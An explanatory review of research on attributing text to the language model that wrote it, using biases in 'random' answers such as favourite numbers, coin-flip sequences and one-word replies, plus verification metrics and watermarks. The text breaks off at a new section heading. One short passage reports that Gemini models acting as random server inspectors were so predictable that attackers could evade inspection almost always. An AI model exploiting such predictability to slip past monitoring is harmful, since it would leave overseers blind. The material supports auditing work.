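# Identifying which language model produced a text from biases in its output

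## What does it mean to identify a model from its text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, such as the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many companies make such models, and the text rarely comes with a reliable label showing which model wrote it. Attribution is the attempt to identify that model. It can work because models differ in their habits of wording and choice. An unintended habit that identifies a model is called a fingerprint.

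Identifying the model that wrote a text has practical uses. A company that pays a reseller for one model may be getting a cheaper one. An investigator may want to know whose model wrote a collection of fraudulent messages. A developer or regulator may want to know whether a new model was trained on text from another company's model.

### How a model picks its words

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and repeats the process for the next token.

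The probabilities are often lopsided. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for displaying them, shows a 449-token answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in which the selected tokens had an average probability of 73.2%. At the 26th position, however, the model selected "intersects", which had a probability of only 1.63%. A second run of the same prompt would very likely produce a different token there.

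The temperature setting controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the probabilities become roughly 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put short questions to 165 models and found that this held for about 90% of the combinations of model and question, as long as the same provider was running the model.

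The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that replies. Both stages shift the probabilities. Bruckner says the probabilities also depend on how the model's vocabulary splits possible answers into tokens and on the software that does the sampling.

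### Questions with no right answer

Any competent model asked for the capital of France will put nearly all its probability on "Paris", so the answer is almost no help in identifying the model. But a request for a random number between 1 and 100 doesn't favour any number, and an unbiased model would give each one a 1% chance. Any preference for particular numbers therefore has to come from the model or the way someone is running it.

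Bruckner asked four models this question 30 times each at temperature 1, and the answers were lopsided. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered mostly 42, 37 and 57. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 concentrated on 47 and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 53, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. A single 42 is poor evidence of which model produced it, since both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max often give that answer. Thirty in a row would point to Qwen3-Max, and a mixture of 42, 37 and 57 would point to GPT-4o. Identifying the model therefore requires enough answers to show their distribution.

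In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and recorded the probabilities of both words at each step. In a fair sequence, the two probabilities would be about equal, and random sampling would determine each word. For most word pairs, the probabilities were within a factor of two of each other in fewer than a quarter of the steps. In the other steps, the model's bias had largely determined the word before sampling.

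This also explains why temperature affects identification. Raising it flattens the distribution, which makes the model's choices more random and its habits harder to detect. In the same experiments, the method matched 97.7% of test samples to the right model and settings at temperature 0.4, and 71.5% at temperature 1.

### Three different tasks

"Which model is this?" can mean several things, and a method that does well at one may do badly at another.

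In closed-set identification, the list of candidates is certain to contain the answer, as when a teacher finds an unsigned essay and knows that one of the thirty pupils in the class wrote it. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) uses this approach. It collects one-word replies to requests such as "Name a sound" and picks the most likely source among 94 models. If the replies come from a model that is not among the 94, the method still returns a name, that of the model's closest relative on the list.

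Now suppose a parent may have written the essay. The task becomes open-set identification, where "nobody in this class" is a possible answer. This is much harder, because the teacher has no sample of the outsider's writing and must decide how odd an essay has to look before ruling out every pupil. When every candidate was on the list, Richardeau and colleagues' method named the right one 77% of the time. When they left 10% of the candidates off the list, it flagged only 41% of the samples from those missing candidates as unknown, and 77% of the samples it flagged came from candidates on the list. They call open-set identification an open problem.

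Verification means checking whether a text came from the one model claimed as its source, as a bank clerk compares the signature on a cheque with the specimen on file. Parikh checked whether services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, were running the models they advertised. One provider claimed to be serving Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the answers it returned matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 candidates. The provider maintained that it was serving Maverick, but did not explain why its bills showed Gemma 4's token counts.

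Researchers differ on what counts as one model. Some name only the family, such as GPT or Claude, while Parikh tries to name the exact release. Richardeau and colleagues treat the same release as a different "instance" if its temperature, system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message) or numerical precision changes. Their 237 instances come from only 25 models. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the method was trying to identify.

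### A text in hand or a model to question

All the methods so far are active. The investigator can query a live model, chooses the questions, and can repeat them until the pattern is clear.

Passive attribution starts from a text that already exists. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) take passages of roughly 90 to 220 words, such as news items and product reviews, and try to identify which of five model families wrote them. This is a more specific task than ordinary AI-text detection, which only addresses whether a machine wrote the text.

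The passive investigator has much less information. The prompt and temperature are usually unknown, someone may have edited the text, and the investigator can't ask the model for more. A method can also mistake a topic's vocabulary for a model's habits. The method of Ko and colleagues was right 99.7% of the time when the test passages resembled the training passages. When both the subject area and the model version were new, accuracy fell to 74.3%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five families.

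Someone auditing a dataset is usually in this second position. The auditor has a file of text, but the model that wrote it may no longer be available and the prompts may be lost. The file is unlikely to contain thirty answers to "name a random number". The auditor can collect new text for comparison from any suspected models that are still available, but the disputed text is fixed. In their survey of the field, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that attribution from outputs alone is easiest to defend as probabilistic evidence.

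### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the method identifies the right source, and it has to be compared with chance. Parikh reports 92.5% accuracy from 40 one-word answers, where random guessing among 94 models would be right 1.1% of the time. The same accuracy with two candidates would be much less impressive, because random guessing would be right half the time.

Chance accuracy can be higher than one divided by the number of options when some options are more common than others. Bruckner assigned models to 19 families with 59.5% accuracy, against a chance rate of 18.4%. Of the 163 models in that test, 30 belonged to Qwen, so always answering "Qwen" would score 18.4%.

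Verification needs other measures because it can wrongly reject an honest seller or wrongly accept an impostor. The method computes a distance between the suspect's answers and the reference answers, and accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold. A stricter threshold makes the first error more common and the second less common. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both errors occur at the same rate.

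Bruckner tested this by splitting each model's answers into halves. Comparing the two halves from the same model gave 165 genuine claims, and comparing halves from different models gave 27,060 false ones. The equal error rate was 7.3%, or about 12 genuine claims rejected and nearly 2,000 false ones accepted.

The area under the ROC curve measures performance across all thresholds instead of at a single one. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the share of genuine claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine claim looks like a better match than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Bruckner obtained an area of 0.971.

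An auditor can't use either number alone to decide what threshold to set for accepting a claim. Accusing an honest provider may do far more harm than missing a dishonest one, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many true claims a method accepts while it keeps false acceptances below a stated limit.

### Watermarks, and asking the model its name

A watermark is a mark that someone adds deliberately. In one well-known design, described by Liu and colleagues, the software favours a pseudorandom subset of the vocabulary each time it picks a token. A checker who can reconstruct the subsets counts the favoured tokens in the text, and a count too high to be chance means that the watermark is present. A fingerprint needs no one's cooperation. A watermark can be stronger evidence, but as Ko and colleagues point out, it exists only where the provider chose to add it.

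Researchers use the words "fingerprint" and "watermark" loosely. In "instructional fingerprinting", for example, a developer trains a model to give a special response to a secret trigger. Liu and colleagues class this as a watermark because the developer adds the signal deliberately.

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. In *CAPTA* (2026), a study of the models behind AI agents, only 8.0% of responses named the exact model correctly, and some models consistently gave the same wrong identity. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The paper suggests that this happens because text from the best-known laboratories is common in other companies' training data.

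The newest models do somewhat better. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models what they were, without a system prompt. They named the right family but could not identify their tier (such as Haiku or Opus) or version. In an ordinary chat product, the system prompt supplies that information. A dishonest reseller could put a false name there, so even a confident and plausible reply is weak evidence on its own, though it can support other evidence. The supposed Llama endpoint gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and Parikh counted this alongside the fingerprint and the billing records.

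### Earlier work

Stylometry identifies authors from measurable habits in their writing, and was first used on human authors. The habits that distinguish writers are often ordinary, such as how frequently they use "the" or "of". Linguists call a person's habitual way of using language an idiolect, and Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Language"* that models have idiolects too. On the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200.

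Researchers in this field studied machine-generated text before they studied chatbots. *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution* (Manjavacas, De Gussem and colleagues, 2017) applied authorship methods to Latin generated by neural networks. *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed that generated text alone can reveal choices made in building and running the generator. For *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (2020), Uchendu, Le and colleagues gave 1,066 news headlines to eight generators and compared the resulting articles with the journalists' originals. A fairly simple classifier, using features such as article length, punctuation and the use of "a" and "the", told the nine sources apart with an average score of 0.90 out of 1. The human articles were among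 the hardest to identify. A larger collection, TuringBench, followed in 2021. *Whodunit?* (2022) describes it as 200,000 news articles from one human source and 19 generators.

The idea of using randomness has a human precedent. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted in *Detecting visual texture patterns in binary sequences through pattern features* (2023), remarked that people inventing random digits tend to avoid using the same digit twice in a row. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) found that people's failures to be random also differ from person to person. Volunteers spoke random digits from 1 to 9 aloud, one per second, in two series of 300 with a 40-minute break between them. From the digits of 115 people, the researchers could tell whether two series came from the same person, with an area under the curve of 96.5%.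 Performance was similar for 20 people who came back a week later, though that group was too small to rule out some decline. Birth dates, telephone numbers and postcodes did not explain the patterns. Richardeau and colleagues cite the result as a human counterpart to the biases that their method uses to identify models.

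## How far from random are the "random" answers of language models?

Many language models have favourite numbers, such as GPT-4o's 42. Entropy, which measures how varied a model's answers are, is the usual way to compare how strongly models favour particular answers.

### Entropy in bits

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is. One bit is the uncertainty of a single fair coin flip. If answer *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the entropy is

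*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂ *p<sub>i</sub>*

A fair draw from 1 to 100 gives each number a probability of 0.01, so the entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. A model that always answers 42 has an entropy of zero.

Suppose a model answers 42 in 70% of cases. Its entropy depends on how it answers in the other 30%. If it always answers 37 in those cases, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits, less than that of a fair coin flip. If it spreads the 30% evenly over the other 99 numbers, the entropy is 2.87 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would be just as unpredictable. That number is 100 for the fair draw and between 1.8 and 7.3 for this model.

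In a census of 165 models, Bruckner asked for letters, colours, animals and cities as well as numbers and coin flips, and found a median entropy of 1.00 bit. The most common answer typically made up 71% of the total. The median combines tasks with very different maximum entropies, from 1 bit for a coin flip to 6.64 bits for a number up to 100. It is also a slight underestimate, because the entropy measured from 30 answers can't exceed 4.9 bits even if the draw is fair.

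### Favourite numbers

Hopkins, Renda and Carbin ran some of the first sampling tests in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023). They asked for whole sequences of numbers, and the models often failed to produce the even spread the prompt required. Coronado-Blázquez asked for one number at a time in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025). The test covered GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. Each model received the request 100 times for every combination of seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2, for a total of 75,600 calls across the six models.

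When asked for a random number between 1 and 5, the models mostly answered 3 or 4 and almost never 1 or 5. Between 1 and 10, every model's most common answer overall was 7, which Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 gave about 80% of the time. The language of the request changed some of these results. Gemini usually answered 1 in Japanese when the range was 1 to 5, and Llama answered 8 more often than 7 in Chinese and Russian when the range was 1 to 10.

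The models differed more when picking a number between 1 and 100. GPT-4o-mini favoured 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. Llama's answers clustered around 42–47 and 81–87. Only Llama and DeepSeek-R1 ever picked a number below 20 or above 90.

Temperature had a limited effect on variety. Mistral and Llama changed little between temperatures of 0.1 and 2. GPT-4o-mini changed more. Asked in Chinese for a number up to 10, it gave a single answer at 0.1 and six different ones at 2. But Gemini, asked in English, still answered 7 every time at temperature 2. Collecting more answers didn't reveal much more variety either. At temperature 0.8, GPT-4o-mini gave 8 different numbers out of a possible 100 in 100 calls, and only 10 in 1,000 calls.

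DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked for a random number, it wrote about dice, coin flips, the digits of pi and its own imaginary birthday, sometimes going through about 40 candidate numbers in one reply. Its answers were still heavily biased, and the number it gave often differed from the one it had just chosen in its reasoning.

Larger and newer models also favour some answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked six models for a number between 1 and 100, 200 times each at temperature 1. Two hundred fair draws would produce about 87 different numbers.

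| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

GPT-5.4's answers vary far more than GPT-4o's, though it still picked 73 at eleven times the rate of a fair draw. Banning a model's most common answer doesn't remove the bias. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of its answers.

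### Coin flips

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) compared an older group of models with people on coin flips. About 80% of people start with heads when they make up a sequence of flips. When asked to flip one fair coin at temperature 1, GPT-4 answered heads 89% of the time and Qwen 2.5 did so 81% of the time. Llama 3.1 answered heads every time, even at temperature 1.5.

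The researchers also asked for 20 flips in a row. A fair coin changes sides 3.5 times on average in eight flips, but most models changed about five times, even at high temperatures. After a single head, GPT-4 gave another head a probability of only 0.1%. People also switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%.

Llama 3 began 97.4% of its coin-flip sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, an opening that a fair coin produces 6.25% of the time. At temperature 1.5, the share was still 81.6%. Llama 3.1 did not have this bias, so this bias can help distinguish the two successive releases.

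### Colours, cities and places in a list

The same kind of bias appears when a random choice is part of a larger writing task. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, had six models each write 1,000 image descriptions of a person in a coat and told them to use seven colours equally often. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. GPT-4o also preferred green (54%), while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred red (54%). Even DeepSeek-V3.2, the most balanced of the six, used green 28% of the time and blue 1%.

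Jang and colleagues had four small open models answer a survey question about which US city they lived in. Converted to bits, the entropy of the answers was about 0.5 for Qwen3-8B, which usually named the same city, and 4.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, which named many. Qwen's entropy rose to 3.4 bits when the researchers switched at random between ten phrasings of the question. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to give them the same questions, because the effect of different wording can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

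Sometimes the bias is toward a position in a list, regardless of the item there. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the most common answer was "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the most common answers became "left" and "right", which were now in the middle. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to play each move a third of the time. Models could describe this strategy but didn't follow it. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for certain positions remained even after Guo and colleagues removed the names of the moves.

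Models also favor certain positions when they place the correct answers in exam questions. Zhao and colleagues told models to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, but GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C, and GPT-4o put 46.8% at B.

Attackers can exploit predictable choices. Gu and colleagues told three recent Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random each time. If every server were equally likely to be inspected, an attacker who hits one server would escape inspection 75% of the time. The models inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker who had studied their choices would escape 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

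### Knowing the odds without following them

Models fail in these ways even though they understand the request. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) had already concluded that models understand probability distributions but sample from them poorly, and Jang and colleagues give a clear example. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It always gave the likelier option, answering A in all 200 separate calls and B in all 200 when they swapped the probabilities. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave the correct proportions.

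Raising the temperature can't fix this because the scores behind the answers are too far apart. In the A-or-B task, the top answer scored 14.75 higher than the other, giving it odds of about 2.5 million to one at temperature 1. The requested odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a gap of only 0.85. Since temperature divides the gap, it would have to be about 17 to produce those odds, and OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

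To test the arithmetic separately from the randomness, Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could convert it into a digit from 0 to 9, and the digits passed a test for an even spread. The models couldn't generate the random number themselves.

Language models follow a requested distribution more closely when asked for many numbers at once than when asked for one at a time. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 distributions, first with a request for 1,000 numbers in one reply and then with 1,000 separate requests. In the single reply, the median model passed the statistical test for one distribution, and the best model passed for six. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed for none. A model writing a long list can choose numbers that balance the earlier ones, which it has no access to when each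 number is requested separately.

That balancing can create patterns too. Gu and colleagues found that the values in one long list from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated every ten numbers. A model's long lists therefore show different biases from its separate answers, and a method trained to identify the model from one may not recognise it from the other.

### Possible causes

**Human preferences in the training text.** People who name a "random" number online favour certain numbers, and a model trained to predict their text learns to give those numbers a high probability after a request for a random one. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal survey of about 9,000 US students, who strongly preferred 7 when choosing between 1 and 10, and an online poll of 200,000 people, in which 7, 37, 73 and 77 were popular choices between 1 and 100. The request itself must affect which number a model gives, because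 a model that gave the most common number in its training text would usually answer 1.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only that the models' choices resemble people's. None of these studies changed the numbers in the training text to see whether a model's favourites changed with them. Direct copying also can't fully explain how models simulate coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found no sequences of ten or more flips in 500,000 documents from C4, a collection of web text used for training, and only 13 in 115,000 documents from a statistics forum. Where the letters H and T did appear in sequence in training collections, mostly in computer code, H was usually followed by another H, whereas the models usually follow H with T. The models may have learned a general idea of what randomness looks like, but nobody has explained Llama 3's fixed opening.

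Tokenization may affect which numbers a model favors. If "42" is a single token, a model can choose between whole numbers in one step. If the vocabulary splits it into "4" and "2", the model must choose the first digit before the second, and a preference for 4 raises the chances of every number from 40 to 49. Coronado-Blázquez did not test this effect for numbers.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested whether tokenization affects coin flips, with mixed results. When Llama 3 wrote its flips without spaces, which changes how they divide into tokens, its rate of switching sides fell from 65% to 38%. But Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 use the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), and only Llama 3 has the fixed opening, so the tokenizer alone can't explain that opening. The researchers also blocked Llama 3.1 from using tokens that contain several flips and saw almost no change in its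 switching. This is weak evidence against an effect of tokenization, because the model wasn't producing such tokens under the prompt they used.

Post-training that rewards one preferred answer may teach a model to repeat that answer even when the user wants variety. This explanation has the strongest experimental support. Gu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 3, an open model, assigned to the digits 0 to 9. The base model gave 3 a probability of 13.2%, and the post-trained version gave it 69.4%. The entropy fell from 3.27 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten digits, to 1.46.

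Jang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They measured how far the models' actual probabilities were from the requested ones using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The average distance was about 0.2 for all three base models, and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 after post-training. They also tested OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Its distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 after the last.

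Extra training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, but not on following instructions, scored 0.17, slightly better than its base model.

The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the assistants saw none, which weakens the comparison. A further experiment removed this difference by keeping the prompt fixed. The researchers took the change that post-training had made to Qwen2.5's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and added it to the base model in varying amounts. The distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it.

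This is good evidence that post-training causes much of the concentration, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't run the same comparison on the largest models or tell which part of post-training contributes most. Some of the problem exists before post-training, since all three base models also failed on the two harder tasks, which had five options with unequal probabilities.

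### Shared biases and individual ones

A strong bias doesn't help identify a model if every model has it. If two models always answer 7, their answers have zero entropy but can't be used to distinguish them. The preferences for 7, for heads, for frequent switching and for the middle of a range are all widespread, so they mainly show that an answer didn't come from a proper random number generator.

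Models' favourite numbers between 1 and 100 are more useful because more of them differ. In Jang and colleagues' results, an answer of 42 barely separates Gemini 3 Flash from GPT-4o, but it would count strongly against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered 47 all 200 times. Preferences for red or green coats, or for B or C as the correct answer, can also separate models.

Many habits are partly shared between models and partly individual. Most of the older models preferred heads, for example, but to different degrees. Llama 3.1 never gave tails, and Qwen 2.5 gave it about a fifth of the time. Differences between models can be large. Bruckner's split-half comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The median was 0.075 within a model and 0.489 between different models.

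## Can a few random numbers or coin flips identify the model?

A model's answers resemble its own earlier answers far more than they resemble another model's. A tester can therefore collect random answers from an unknown model and look for the closest match among known ones. To collect such answers, Bruckner asks for one word at a time, several hundred times. Richardeau and colleagues ask for long sequences of two symbols, and Meng and colleagues ask for a single long list of whole numbers.

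### One word at a time

Bruckner's test has ten tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or city, each written in four languages, for a total of 40 questions. The census sent each question to each of 165 models about 30 times at temperature 1 and asked for a one-word reply. A model's fingerprint is its set of 40 answer distributions, which show how often it gave each answer to each question.

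The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two models are on one question. Let *P* and *Q* be their answer distributions, and let *M* be the average of the two, in which each answer has the mean of its two probabilities. With *H* for entropy in bits, the divergence is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)

An equivalent form is ½ Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*m<sub>i</sub>*) + ½ Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* log₂(*q<sub>i</sub>*/*m<sub>i</sub>*). Mixing two models' answers makes them harder to predict only if the models answer differently. The divergence is the uncertainty that mixing adds, which is at most one bit.

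Suppose one model answers 42 in 70% of cases and 37 in the rest, while another always answers 42. In the average of the two, 42 has a probability of 85% and 37 has 15%, which gives an entropy of 0.61 bits. The first model's entropy is 0.88 bits and the second's is zero, which average 0.44, so the divergence is 0.61 − 0.44 = 0.17 bits. If the second model always answered 37 instead, the divergence would be 0.49 bits.

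Bruckner then averages over the questions. For models *A* and *B* and *n* questions, the distance is

*D*(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ JSD(*P<sub>c</sub>*, *Q<sub>c</sub>*)

where *P<sub>c</sub>* and *Q<sub>c</sub>* are the two models' distributions for question *c*. Averaging helps because two models that share a favourite number are unlikely to share their favourites on all 40 questions.

The distance is almost never zero, even between two batches of answers from the same model, because a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the model's distribution. In Bruckner's split-half test, where each half held about 15 answers per question, the median distance was 0.140 between halves from the same model and 0.463 between different models. Same-model and different-model distances overlap a little, which explains the 7.3% equal error rate with all 40 questions.

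Fewer questions also work, though less well. The equal error rate was 23.3% with one randomly chosen question, 10.6% with eight and 9.5% with sixteen, so most of the improvement comes from the first eight. Each question still needs about 15 repetitions, so eight questions take about 120 queries and the full set takes about 600.

These checks require many queries but very little text. Bruckner estimates that a 16-question check, with 240 one-token replies, costs hundredths of a cent for a typically priced model and a few cents for an expensive one.

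### The same model at another provider

The split-half test is easy in one respect, since both halves come from the same collection and the same mix of providers. A customer checking a reseller will usually have to compare its output with a reference from another source. Bruckner tested this situation with 31 models that two or more providers were running. The median distance between providers of the same model was 0.227, clearly more than sampling noise but about half the distance between different models. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

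Some pairs of providers were much further apart. The distance between Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at another provider, Parasail, was 0.716, well above the median for different models. For GPT-4, the distance between Microsoft's Azure service and OpenAI's own was 0.392. Ten of the 34 pairs of providers were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

A large distance doesn't prove that a provider has substituted another model. Providers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save money, and some may be running an older release. Bruckner lists such innocent explanations beside the results and treats each mismatch as a statistical deviation, without accusing the provider.

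The most striking match in the census was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer marketed as its own proprietary model, and Qwen3-235B, an open model that anyone can download and run. The distance between them was 0.141, almost exactly the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers, so the two endpoints were indistinguishable on these 40 questions. The test can't show whether Writer was running Qwen unchanged or had trained it further without changing these habits.

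### Families and derivatives

The same distances can suggest a model's family. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, which gave the 59.5% accuracy reported earlier.

The method's success varied widely between model families. It recognised 19 of 21 GPT models and 10 of 12 models from the Chinese GLM family, and it never assigned a model from another family to GLM. It recognised only 7 of 12 Claude models. A leftover category of 17 models from unrelated companies also lowered the average, because those models have no common origin for the method to detect.

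Two derivative models show why a nearest neighbour is uncertain evidence of ancestry. Cogito v2.1, whose developer started from a DeepSeek V3 base model, was closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. But Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models, at 0.303, than to any Llama. Bruckner attributes this to heavy post-training that overwrote the inherited habits. Since both matches were at a distance of about 0.3, the distance alone can't show whether a nearest neighbour belongs to the model's real family.

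The census also left out models that always reason before answering. Bruckner argues that an answer given after a page of reasoning comes from a different process than an immediate one, so mixing the two could group models by how they answer instead of by origin. Leaving them out was sensible for the study, but we don't know how well the test would work on such models.

### When every model says "oak"

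Another weakness of one-word questions is that nearly every model gives the same answer to many of them. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, and also to pick a word, repeating each question eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

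Such answers reveal little about the source. If a share *p* of the other models' replies contain an answer, its surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits, so rarer answers have higher surprisal. "Oak" has a surprisal of about 0.07 bits. "Honesty", the most common virtue, made up only 23% of the answers and has a surprisal of about 2.1 bits, so a question about virtues should separate models better than one about trees.

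Models that avoid the most common answer often agree on the second choice. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. Even an unusual and consistent habit may not be unique to one model. Claude Fable 5 named mango as a fruit in eight replies out of eight, and so did GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company, while most models said apple. Claude Fable 5 also named gouda as a cheese every time. Several such answers together are better evidence than any one of them.

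Parikh found that models from the same family gave the same rare answers more often than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict. Parikh had to pool whole families to see this, since with eight replies per question, no single pair of models shared enough rare answers to stand out.

One-word answers can still identify a model, and they worked well in Parikh's *Forty Questions*. But the choice of questions matters a great deal, and not every question without a right answer is useful.

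### One coin flip and a sequence of flips

A single coin flip is an especially poor way to identify a model, because it has only two possible answers and most models prefer the same one. GPT-4 picks heads 89% of the time and Qwen 2.5 picks it 81% of the time, so telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 210 flips.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, measured how well several kinds of random request could separate one model from another, among six Qwen3 models of different sizes, as the number of queries grew. Separate coin flips never reached an area under the curve of 0.95 within 48 queries. They gave almost no evidence at the standard temperature of 1 and began to give some only at temperature 2. Some requests for a short sequence reached 0.95 with a single query.

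In one of those requests, the model replies with 16 binary symbols. The method identified the right Qwen3 model 92.7% of the time from one reply and 99.8% of the time from eight. All six candidates come from one family, so they are harder to tell apart than six unrelated models would be, though there are only six to choose from.

A sequence works better than separate flips because its order contains information. Two models may both produce half heads and half tails, but one may switch sides more often or always start the same way, as Llama 3 did with heads, tails, heads, heads. Separate flips can't show these patterns because the model doesn't have its previous answers.

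Zhang and colleagues also tested 17 models on OpenRouter, mostly commercial ones, asking for eight random digits per reply. Accuracy rose from 68% with one reply to 98% with 32, but asking for longer replies had no consistent effect. Each new reply is an independent draw from the model, while the symbols within a reply depend on those before them and partly repeat the same information.

### Five hundred symbols at a time

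FLIPS, a method by Richardeau and colleagues, prompts a model for 500 symbols drawn at random from two fragments of text, such as "City" and "load". The prompt includes an example of 30 symbols. FLIPS then converts the reply into zeros and ones and summarises it with 57 statistics.

Of these, 32 come from a set of tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for checking random number generators. They test, for instance, whether the two symbols are equally common within short blocks, or whether the sequence contains a repeating cycle. The other 25 measure biases that a language model is likely to have. Nineteen describe how each symbol depends on the previous ones, such as how often a one follows two zeros. Six mainly describe how the sequence begins, because the prompt influences the first symbols most directly.

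A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from about 300 sequences per candidate. It chooses the language model, and a second classifier then chooses among that model's configurations, which differ in temperature, system prompt or quantization. To combine evidence from several sequences, the method multiplies the probabilities assigned to each candidate, so many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. If the odds from each sequence were only 60 to 40 in favour of the right candidate over its rival, the combined odds from 32 sequences would be more than 400,000 to one.

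A model's biases remain visible in such sequences despite random sampling because the model usually gives one symbol most of the probability. If that symbol has a probability of 95%, sampling nearly always selects it.

The model's preferences also change from step to step, because its scores for the next symbol depend on the sequence so far. After two zeros in a row, for example, it may strongly favour a one. In a proper random generator, each symbol is independent of the earlier ones. Over 500 symbols, the model's patterns recur many times, and statistics that measure dependence between symbols detect them.

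A low temperature makes these reactions even more regular. Odds of 9 to 1 at temperature 1 become 243 to 1 at temperature 0.4, so the less likely symbol almost never appears. This helps explain why FLIPS was more accurate at the lower temperature.

### Which differences the sequences reveal

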